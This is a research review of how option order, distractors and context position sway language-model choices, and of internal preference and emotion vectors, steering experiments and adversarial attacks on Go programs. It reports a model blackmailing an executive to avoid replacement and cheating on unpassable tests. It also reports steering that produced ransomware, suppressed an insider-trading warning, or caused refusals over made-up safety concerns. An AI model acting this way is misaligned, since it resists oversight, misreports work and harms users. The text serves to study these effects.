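The order in which a model sees options affects its choice more when the options are otherwise similar. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 17 models two product pages to compare. When the products differed in rating and price, order had a significant effect on 4 of the models. When the researchers matched rating and price, order had a significant effect on 13, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 percentage points to 47. Among 30 people who chose between the unmatched pairs, the effect was 4 points and not significant.

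Order affects a model's choice even when one option is clearly worse. Its effect is therefore not limited to breaking ties between equal options, which would do little harm. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared the original design of a machine learning experiment with a version containing a planted flaw, and often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects. When it was right in only one order, it still identified the planted flaw in its explanation 92 percent of the time. It could evidently recognise these flaws, but whether it acted on them depended on which design came first.

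Some studies find little position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45 and 58 percent of the time. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models ten options each and found negligible bias overall, though in one cultural category the first position got 15.6 percent of choices rather than the 10 percent expected without bias. Such totals can hide position bias because opposite leanings can cancel out, both across the models that *CCD-Bench* pools and within a single model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the overall imbalance equals the share of questions on which reordering changes the chosen option, multiplied by how unevenly the choices on those questions are spread across positions. For example, a model that always takes the first option on 20 percent of questions and always takes the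 second on another 20 percent shows no overall imbalance, even though its answers to 40 percent of questions depend on order.

The order in which offers arrive can matter more than their position in a list. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents bought services from simulated businesses. List position had only modest effects, but every model strongly favoured the first business to send a proposal. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. This is an extreme case of salience, since an agent that accepts immediately gives later offers no weight.

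Whether reasoning reduces order effects depends on the model. In Cherep and colleagues' matched comparison, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 had order effects of only 4 and 5 points, neither significant. Two other reasoning models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had effects of 44 and 47 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models with and without a chain of thought. Written reasoning increased the position bias in three of them (for example, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B) and reversed it in Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also tended to make choices more consistent, which can inflate such estimates but wouldn't reverse their sign.

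### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant information can change a model's answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to maths word problems. All six models it tested got worse, with steeper losses on problems that required more reasoning. On problems with a reasoning depth of five, the share of steps that Grok-3-Beta got right fell from 43 to 19 percent.

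*DAGGER* (2026) also used maths problems. Distractors lowered the accuracy of ordinary models by up to 40.7 points, and the most harmful distractors gave quantities for something related to the subject of the problem. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, but used about five times as many tokens.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets with unhelpful text added. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell by 9.0 percent with a random document, 19.6 percent with an unrelated chat and 38.3 percent with a "hard negative", which is text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Random documents are the cleanest test of prominence, because a hard negative may also suggest a wrong answer.

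Lee and colleagues' headline figure is a drop of about 80 percent in the average score of a small model with hard negatives. That figure depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate, and one of this model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large loss of 45 percent.

More reasoning doesn't always filter out distractors. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as the chain of thought grew longer, though this could be because hard questions cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared vision-language models, which process images and text, to versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned the distractors more often,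 and mentions were much more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Once a distractor is in the written reasoning, it can influence every later step.

### Position in a long text

Models often use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), models read ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. The negative review influenced the answer more when it was first or last than in the middle. The pattern seems to be at least partly learned. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that training on long-term recall favoured the beginning of a text, training on short-term recall favoured the end, and training on both favoured the beginning and end over the middle.

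The surrounding text affects what a model takes into account as much as position does. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school maths problems in the middle or at the end of prompts 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, and filled the rest with solved problems, unsolved problems or unrelated prose. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the filler was solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of problems at the end of a 64,000-token prompt and 8 percent in the middle. With unrelated prose at the same length, its accuracy was 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. Across the five models in the first round, 76 percent of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 percent at the end.

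Newer models did better, but only with some fillers. When the filler consisted of solved problems, three of the four newer models stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. With unsolved problems as filler, all four lost 16 to 56 points in the middle position, and whether reasoning mode was on made no clear difference.

Salience may not fully explain the results with unsolved problems. A question at the end of a prompt is normally the one the user wants answered, but the purpose of a question among many other unanswered ones is unclear. Moving the problem may therefore change its apparent purpose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate an effect of position from interference by similar questions. They found that adding a copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy to within 4 points in all nine models at 8,000 tokens,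 which fits either explanation.

Information in the middle of the input isn't always at a disadvantage. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether models followed it, in lists of up to ten instructions. A model may also still need information that it uses poorly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that cutting the middle out of a long text removes the answer if the answer is there.

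### Telling salience from valuation

A model may choose the first hotel on a list because the first position gives it an advantage, or because it rates that hotel higher. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary a feature's prominence and its meaning one at a time, keeping the other fixed.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, does both at the level of whole options. He gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in two orders, while prices, review scores and other attributes varied. For choices between two hotels he fitted

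P(first) = σ(c + price difference term + γ·(other differences))

where γ holds the weights of the other attributes. Swapping the hotels reverses the sign of every difference but leaves c alone, so c captures a constant pull towards the first position. Suppose a model books a certain hotel 80 percent of the time when it is listed first and 60 percent when it is listed second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the hotel's own advantage, and half their difference, 0.49, is the pull of the first position. Without that pull, the model would book the hotel about 71 percent of the time.

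Five of the 28 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, chose the first option at least 88 percent of the time, and Kireyev did not estimate preferences for them. The estimated preferences of the other models varied widely. At a reference price of $250 a night, an extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano.

Allouah and colleagues also meet both conditions for whole options, as do Cherep and colleagues. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimates position bias separately from risk aversion. Allouah and colleagues' prompts provide further evidence that salience and valuation are distinct. Telling agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price, but some of the position bias remained. The distractor and long-context experiments vary only what surrounds the relevant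 information or where it is, so they can't measure valuation. The summary study varies neither prominence nor meaning.

Even the shopping experiments don't separate weight from value. They move an entire listing, so the estimated effect of a rating is still the product of the two, as in the toy hiring model. Separating them would require making the rating more or less prominent without changing the number. Kireyev found that changing the prompt's format systematically shifted the dollar valuations but preserved their order, which may be an effect of prominence.

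A position effect could also be a learned preference for the position itself. Suppose a bad hotel has a score of −1 and a good one a score of +1. If the top position doubles the weight of whatever is there, moving the bad hotel up lowers its score to −2, and moving the good one up raises its score to +2. If the top position adds 1, both scores rise. The formulas that Kireyev and Allouah and colleagues fitted allow only for a fixed bonus, so they can't distinguish these two effects. An experiment could distinguish them by testing whether the top position makes a bad option less likely to win.

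## Do models represent how good an option is?

Researchers can't use a model's choices alone to separate the weight it gives a feature from the value it places on that feature. They could measure value more directly if the model had an internal representation of how good each option is. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They call a representation *evaluative* if it captures how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like. For example, a model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive.

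In practice the two are easy to confuse. If a model avoids harmful tasks, a direction that only represents harmfulness will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore set three tests for an evaluative representation:

- It predicts what the model chooses, across different tasks and contexts.
- It changes when the model's evaluation of an option changes, even if the option stays the same.
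- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

A direction for harmfulness might well predict the model's choices, and steering along it might change them. But a threatening letter is just as harmful when the model plays a villain who enjoys writing it, so a purely descriptive direction shouldn't change with the role.

### Finding a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues tested two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They assembled 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests that models often refuse. The model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose which one to complete. The researchers then gave each task a *utility*, a number fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of task i as varying around an average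 μ_i with a spread of s_i:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, a task whose average utility is higher by 1 is preferred 76 percent of the time. The formula plays the same role as the Bradley-Terry model in preference training, but uses Φ instead of the logistic function.

To build the probe, they ran each task through the model on its own, recorded the activations x at the end of the user's message, and fitted a linear regression:

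predicted utility = w·x + b

They call the weights w the *preference vector*. They fitted it on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and tested it on a further 1,000. They recorded the activations after giving the model a single task and before it wrote anything. Whatever the probe recovers is therefore present before the model compares options or deliberates, as the definition of an evaluative prior requires.

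On tasks new to the probe, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, accounting for roughly 75 and 89 percent of the variance. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could predict the utilities well just by detecting what kind of task the text describes. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same regression to the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors but doesn't choose between tasks. The encoder's output predicted the utilities less well than the activations did, and the gap was larger on topics left out of the fitting. Because they fitted the baseline to the same utilities, it could also pick up any evaluative information in the text, so it isn't purely descriptive.

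The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it wasn't trained on truth. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are roughly normal, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91 percent of the time in Gemma and 82 percent in Qwen. It is not obvious why a direction that responded only to topics or task types would do this.

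### Does it change when the evaluation changes?

The simplest way to change a model's evaluation is to tell it what to like. Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score for each task with the change in how often the model chose it. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.88 when the prompt gave the model reasons both to like and to dislike a task. For example, a prompt might say that the model loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and the task might be a maths problem about cheese.

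In another experiment, researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence, so that the character found talks on AI either fascinating or painfully dull. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the edit raised each task's probe score. The task matching the edited interest came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The tasks stayed the same, so the probe's score can't depend on their content alone.

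The probe's average ranking of harmful and harmless responses reversed when a prompt made Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in suffering. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a response fulfilling each request into the assistant's turn, and computed the probe's score at the end of that turn. With Gemma as the ordinary assistant, the harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one on average. With Gemma as Kross, it scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign. Gemma's gap also didn't change sign when it played Aura, a persona that claims to have experiences, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal.

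The clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of a response that was already written. At the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed in both models without reversing, and in Qwen it didn't reverse at the end of the response either. The encoder's scores can also reverse, as those for true and false statements did under an instruction to lie.

The villain's preference for harm shows up fully only after a harmful response, so it is weaker evidence of a prior, meaning an evaluation made in advance, than the cheese and biography results. The value axis that Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B also showed little of a trained preference until the preferred word appeared in the model's own answer.

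### Steering choices

To test whether the preference vector affects choice, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it from those at the other's. They did this in layer 23 of Gemma, on 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. As the strength rose from −6 to +6 percent of the typical activation size, Gemma went from choosing the task with the added vector about 1 percent of the time to about 99 percent. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. The researchers chose the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory.

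Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one reliably made Gemma choose the other, but adding it to one made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose that task, possibly because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly.

Adding a vector to a task's tokens might also just make the task more prominent. If prominence multiplies an option's value, making a bad option more prominent should make Gemma less likely to choose it. But when Gemma chose between two harmful tasks, adding the vector to one made Gemma more likely to choose it, so the vector does more than amplify a fixed negative value. It could still favor a task by a constant amount regardless of its value, as placing the task at the top of a list might. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on the task's salience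 in its context.

The same direction can override refusals. Adding it to all tokens at 5 percent strength raised Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts from 0 to 65 percent, and the output included working ransomware. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some ordinary requests, citing made-up safety concerns. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 100 to 70 percent, and with sensitive but legitimate ones to 35 percent. In at least one case, though, adding the direction made Gemma turn down a task as beneath it, so the direction doesn't simply control whether Gemma refuses.

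Steering with the vector also affected whether Gemma raised ethical concerns in long documents. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to that passage suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. In harmless versions of the scenarios, subtracting the vector from the matching passage led to a false warning 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for an unrelated passage of similar length. So an engineer who steered a model to make it more willing to do certain tasks could unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

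### Does the model normally use it?

Steering shows that adding a large amount of a direction can change Gemma's choices, but not whether Gemma relies on that direction without steering. To test this, Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from the activations at every token and asked Gemma to choose again. It made the same choice in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, even when they deleted the vector from layer 23, where steering had worked best. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 percent the same.

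Their simplest explanation is that Gemma computes its choice from many directions and can do without this one. They also suggest that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to affect choices. The control is some evidence against the second explanation, because each random deletion also removed only one direction and did change choices.

Other evidence also suggests that the information is spread out. After removing the preference vector, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, and it predicted utilities for familiar kinds of tasks almost as well as the first probe. Only the original vector worked well on topics left out of the fitting. So the preference vector appears to be the most general of several directions that carry information about what Gemma prefers. Unchanged behaviour after the removal doesn't prove that Gemma never used the vector, as Barez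 and colleagues warn about such deletions.

Steering had little effect on Qwen. At the layer the researchers tested most closely, the probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946, but steering changed the share of choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and such models may need other steering methods. For now, Qwen's preferences can be decoded from a direction, but there is no evidence that the direction causes them.

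In another experiment on Gemma, the researchers tested where the model represents its choice after reading the tasks. They copied activations from the end of a prompt into the same prompt with the two tasks in reverse order, which changed the choice in 57 percent of cases. Copying one layer at a time worked mainly in layers 28 to 34, whereas steering the tasks had worked in layers 17 to 26. This suggests that Gemma evaluates the tasks first and then gathers the result at the end of the prompt.

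In a smaller set of prompts, copying the activations changed the choice about 84 percent of the time. It still did so about 31 percent of the time when Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so part of the signal seems to be just a position, such as "the second task". The rest seems to depend on the preferred task being one of the options. They call this evidence tentative.

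### The same direction in different personas

A *persona* is the character a model plays, by default a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to play six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and the villain, and measured each persona's preferences separately. They then tested how well the probe fitted to the assistant's choices predicted these preferences. If the probe only predicted what the assistant would like, it should predict another persona's preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do.

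The assistant probe's predictions matched every persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. The villain's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The latter correlation is still weak, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variance. The probes also still reflected much of their original persona's preferences. Across 30 pairs of non-default personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it came from and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict.

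Steering transferred more fully. The assistant's vector moved the share of choices going to the steered task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over the six personas. Adding the vector to a helpful task made even the villain choose it. This suggests that the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt, since greater obedience should have pushed the villain towards harm whichever task the researchers steered.

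In open-ended conversation, the vector's effect depended on who was speaking. At 3 percent strength, another model's rating of how evil the villain sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The ordinary assistant's rating stayed at about 1, near the bottom of the scale, at every strength. The villain's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 95 percent, while the assistant's was 45 percent at the same strength.

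A high score therefore seems to mean something like "good by this character's standards". Someone monitoring a model with the probe would need to know which persona was active before they could interpret a high score on a harmful task. Gilg and colleagues point out that the same problem could affect other safety probes, such as lie detectors, if developers train them on one persona and the model later adopts another.

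Personas created by further training may not share the direction at all. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe gave a correlation of only −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist's probe gave +0.05 on the assistant. Correlations between prompted personas in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.7. But a probe fitted to the standard Llama 3.1 8B partly worked on versions that another team had fine-tuned into different characters. Both clear failures, in steering and in transfer to the sadist, came from Qwen, by far the largest of the three models. This may be because smaller models have to reuse one direction for many characters, while larger ones have room for separate directions.

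### Emotion concepts and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from emotion words instead of choices. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed directions that also vary a lot in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

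To measure preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. Presenting every pair in both orders should largely cancel out any constant bias towards the first option. They used Claude's answers to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Being trusted scored 2465, compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for defrauding the elderly.

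They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how far the activations at the activity's tokens lay along each emotion vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. For the steering test, they added an emotion vector to half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Among the 35 vectors they tested, those that correlated more strongly with the ratings also shifted them more (r = 0.85).

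The standard Elo formula turns a difference D between two ratings into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. If the other activity's rating doesn't change, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would have about a 77 percent chance after gaining 212 points and about a 15 percent chance after losing 303. The shifts change the chance much less when the two ratings are far apart. Defrauding the elderly has about a 1 percent chance of being chosen over formatting tables, and 212 extra points would raise that to about 3 percent. The intervention was also strong, at half the typical size of the activations.

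The correlation alone could reflect description rather than evaluation. Fraud is a hostile act whoever considers it, so the "hostile" vector might predict the ratings because it represents what the activity involves. The vectors do respond to more than individual words. When the Tylenol dose a user reported taking for pain was changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, with the rest of the message the same, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. But changing the dose changes the facts as well as the evaluation. A cleaner test would keep the facts fixed and change only what the model favours, as Gilg and colleagues did with biographies.

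Some of the same vectors affect serious misbehaviour. In one scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 22 percent of runs without steering and in 72 percent with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 5 percent. Adding "calm" at the same strength reduced blackmail to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, raising the strength of "desperate" from −10 to +10 percent increased the cheating rate from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example of this cheating, the model's text showed no sign of desperation.

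Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a single scale from negative to positive would leave out something that affects the model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion, and stress that the term doesn't imply that Claude feels anything.

The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a user's or a fictional character's, and the researchers found no sign of a persistent emotional state attached to Claude. The vectors therefore don't seem to belong to the assistant persona. Before post-training, the model already had largely similar preferences. The main exceptions were misaligned and unsafe activities, which the model consistently preferred less after post-training.

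### Hidden valence

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these steering experiments on it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) also tested whether a vector made from emotional text can move choices, but they used seven open models and a different experiment from the 64-activity study. They cite related findings on open models, including a pain-related direction that Berg and two other researchers found in 25 of them.

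*Valence* is the positive or negative character of a state or representation. The term does not imply that anything is felt. To get a valence vector, Berg and Kaiser had a model write 224 short passages about positive states such as relief, 224 about negative ones such as dread, and 96 neutral ones. They took the difference between the average activations for the positive and negative passages, then removed from it the main directions along which activations for the neutral passages varied.

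In each session, a model "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it wrote a few sentences about its present experience there. The researchers steered it along the valence vector during visits to one zone only. They then switched steering off and asked in which zone it would like to continue. They measured the preference as

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

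Positive steering made the descriptions more cheerful and raised m. But the model could have read its own descriptions and chosen the zone that sounded nicer. To separate this effect from any others, Berg and Kaiser used the *key-value cache*. As a transformer reads, it stores the attention keys and content vectors for each token so it doesn't have to recompute them. It uses these stored vectors when it later chooses a zone. Two runs can therefore contain the same text but have different caches if one was steered.

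When the researchers reprocessed a transcript without steering, the words alone still affected the choice, and the original cache added to the effect. In a stricter version, the model wrote all its descriptions unsteered, and the researchers steered it only while it reread the visits to one zone to build the cache. In one such session with OLMo-2-32B, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with it, so the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model named the same zone in both cases. The effect often changes the probabilities before it is large enough to change the answer.

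The effect of the hidden state was robust in five of the seven models. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and, surprisingly, Gemma-3-27B, in which the preference vector had shifted choices almost completely. The two experiments used different vectors and steered at different depths. Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, whereas the preference vector had worked best in layers 17 to 26. This might explain the different results, but neither team tested it.

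Their best evidence against a pure salience effect is that asking which zone to avoid, instead of where to continue, reversed the effect of steering in every model that had shown one. If steering only made a zone more prominent, the model should name it more often in answer to both questions. Taking half the difference between the two results cancels any constant tendency to name the steered zone, much as Kireyev's comparison of both hotel orders separates preference from position. On this measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. However, the effect in Qwen3-32B came entirely from the question about avoiding, and the effect in Gemma shrank at the highest steering strengths.

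Vectors for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow had smaller effects than valence vectors in the five models. Some shifted choices the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which looks more like a general aversion to steering than a preference for one side of the contrast. Most models could still accurately reproduce their earlier descriptions after valence steering, so the steering probably doesn't change their choices by garbling their memories of the zones.

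The preference seems to attach to the zone rather than to the model's own experience of it. In transcripts where someone else visited the zones, steering the passages about her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested, though they varied with the wording of the question. Steering also changed the models' predictions about which zone a third person would choose, even though that person had visited neither.

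Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that would cancel steering on its next response. It used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent under random steering. In one conversation, it cancelled the steering in the same message in which it denied having any experiences. It didn't seek positive steering any more often than it used the same tool when it wasn't being steered. This experiment didn't keep the text fixed, so the model may have been reacting to the negative tone of its own replies.

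None of this establishes that the models feel anything, and Berg and Kaiser doubt that any behavioural experiment could. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad.

### When valence starts to affect choice

Berg and Kaiser also used four saved versions of OLMo-2-32B to see when the link between hidden valence and choice appears in training. Each version processed the same transcripts, with and without steering. In the base model, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect was still small after training on example answers, grew mainly during preference training with DPO, and declined slightly during reinforcement learning, the final stage.

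The valence vector hardly changed. The vectors computed separately for each version had cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. So pretraining had already produced the direction, and preference training seems to have connected it to choice. Berg and Kaiser suggest that during DPO the model learns to associate positively valenced representations with the preferred responses. This would fit the way networks learn to use whichever available feature helps them get the training examples right.

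The base model's difficulty in answering the question probably doesn't explain most of the increase. The base model barely favoured zones that the visible descriptions made sound pleasant, but training on example answers should have largely fixed that, and most of the increase came afterwards. The comparison covers one family of models, with 80 runs per version, and the zones meant nothing to the model beforehand. The base version of Claude already had preferences among described activities, so DPO may matter more for acting on a newly attached value than for preferences that a model can work out from the text.

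## How do learned priors guide an explicit search?

In a language model, the same network produces both the initial preference for an option and the reasoning about it, so it is hard to measure how much each affects the decision. Programs that play board games separate the two. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, called the *policy* or prior P, and an estimate of who will win, called the *value*. A separate algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to look ahead.

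The search needs a guide because it can't try everything. If a Go player has 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 8 million possible sequences of three moves and more than 10¹⁸ of eight. The search therefore builds its tree one position at a time. On each *visit* it walks down from the current position, and at every turn it follows the move with the largest

Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rated highly in advance but the search has hardly examined. At the opponent's turns, the search assumes that the opponent picks by the same rule. Once the search has used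 all its visits, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

The value estimate is literally an evaluative prior, since it rates a position before any search. P is closer to salience because it sets how much of the search each move receives, but it also reflects which moves did well in training.

### An example with two moves

Suppose a position has two moves, with priors of 0.90 and 0.10, and c is 1.5. Every visit to the favoured move returns a value of 0.5, and the search treats the unvisited move as having a Q of 0. After N visits, all to the favoured move, the scores are

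favoured: 0.5 + 1.35·√N/(1+N)

unvisited: 0.15·√N

At 25 visits, the favoured move leads by 0.760 to 0.750. At 26, it trails by 0.755 to 0.765, so the search tries the other move for the first time. If the other move's prior is 0.01 instead, the search first tries it after about 1,300 visits, and if the prior is 0.001, after about 113,000. For small priors, the favoured move's bonus hardly matters, so the number of visits before the first try is roughly (0.5/(c·P))², which is inversely proportional to the square of the prior.

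If the neglected move wins the game, a search of 1,000 visits can discover this at a prior of 0.10 but not at 0.01. The search can correct the prior only for moves whose prior is high enough for them to be examined. The correction also depends on the new position receiving a high value estimate, unless the search reaches the end of a game, where the actual result replaces the estimate.

Designers can shorten the wait for a move's first visit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, sets the Q of an unvisited move to the average value of the current position minus β·√(total prior of the moves already tried), rather than to 0. If that average is 0.5 and the constant β is 0.2, the move with a prior of 0.10 gets its first visit after 13 visits instead of 26, but the one with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit only after about 350.

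AlphaZero and KataGo train the policy to imitate the outcome of the search, so a move that the search ignores gets a lower prior and becomes even less likely to be searched next time, unless something else forces the program to explore it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested standard AlphaZero training on games for which perfect play is known, including Chomp, and found that the trained programs still played far from perfectly. An extra training signal brought them much closer to perfect play, which suggests that what the network learned from its own search was the bottleneck.

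### Reading what AlphaZero has learned

Researchers can recover some of this learned knowledge from the network's activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to track human chess concepts during training. By the end, the probes could predict many of these concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had trained without human games. Many became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. AlphaZero may not use these concepts to choose its moves, even though probes can decode them.

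*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people had not already named. It found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network without human labels, using AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions. To test whether people could understand and apply these concepts, they had four of the world's top grandmasters study example positions. The method found only some of the possible concepts, and one plan can combine several. Both studies concern the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero, and a network can encode a great deal of sound knowledge but still evaluate one kind of position very inaccurately.

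### The groups that KataGo misjudges

KataGo had such a blind spot. In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture an opponent's connected group by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

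Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the network was behind. In a sample of 250 games, the network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent after its last move, but it won only 1.2 percent of them. A little search corrected this error. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits.

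Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule to stop KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This adversary sets up a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed loop of its own stones, which the adversary slowly encircles and captures. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search and 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more visits than KataGo needs to play better than any human. It still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 at 10 million. Otherwise, the adversary plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

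For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before its group was captured. This value estimate was clearly wrong. Because the policy and value share most of one network, the same error probably also lowers the prior of the moves that would save the group.

To see how much more search would help, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 50,000 visits KataGo ranked a correct move first in five of the positions, and with 500,000 in eight. In another five positions, from games KataGo had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary's training seems to have favoured traps that take a lot of search to find. In a sample of games against KataGo using 10 million visits,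 the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less and faced an earlier version of the adversary.

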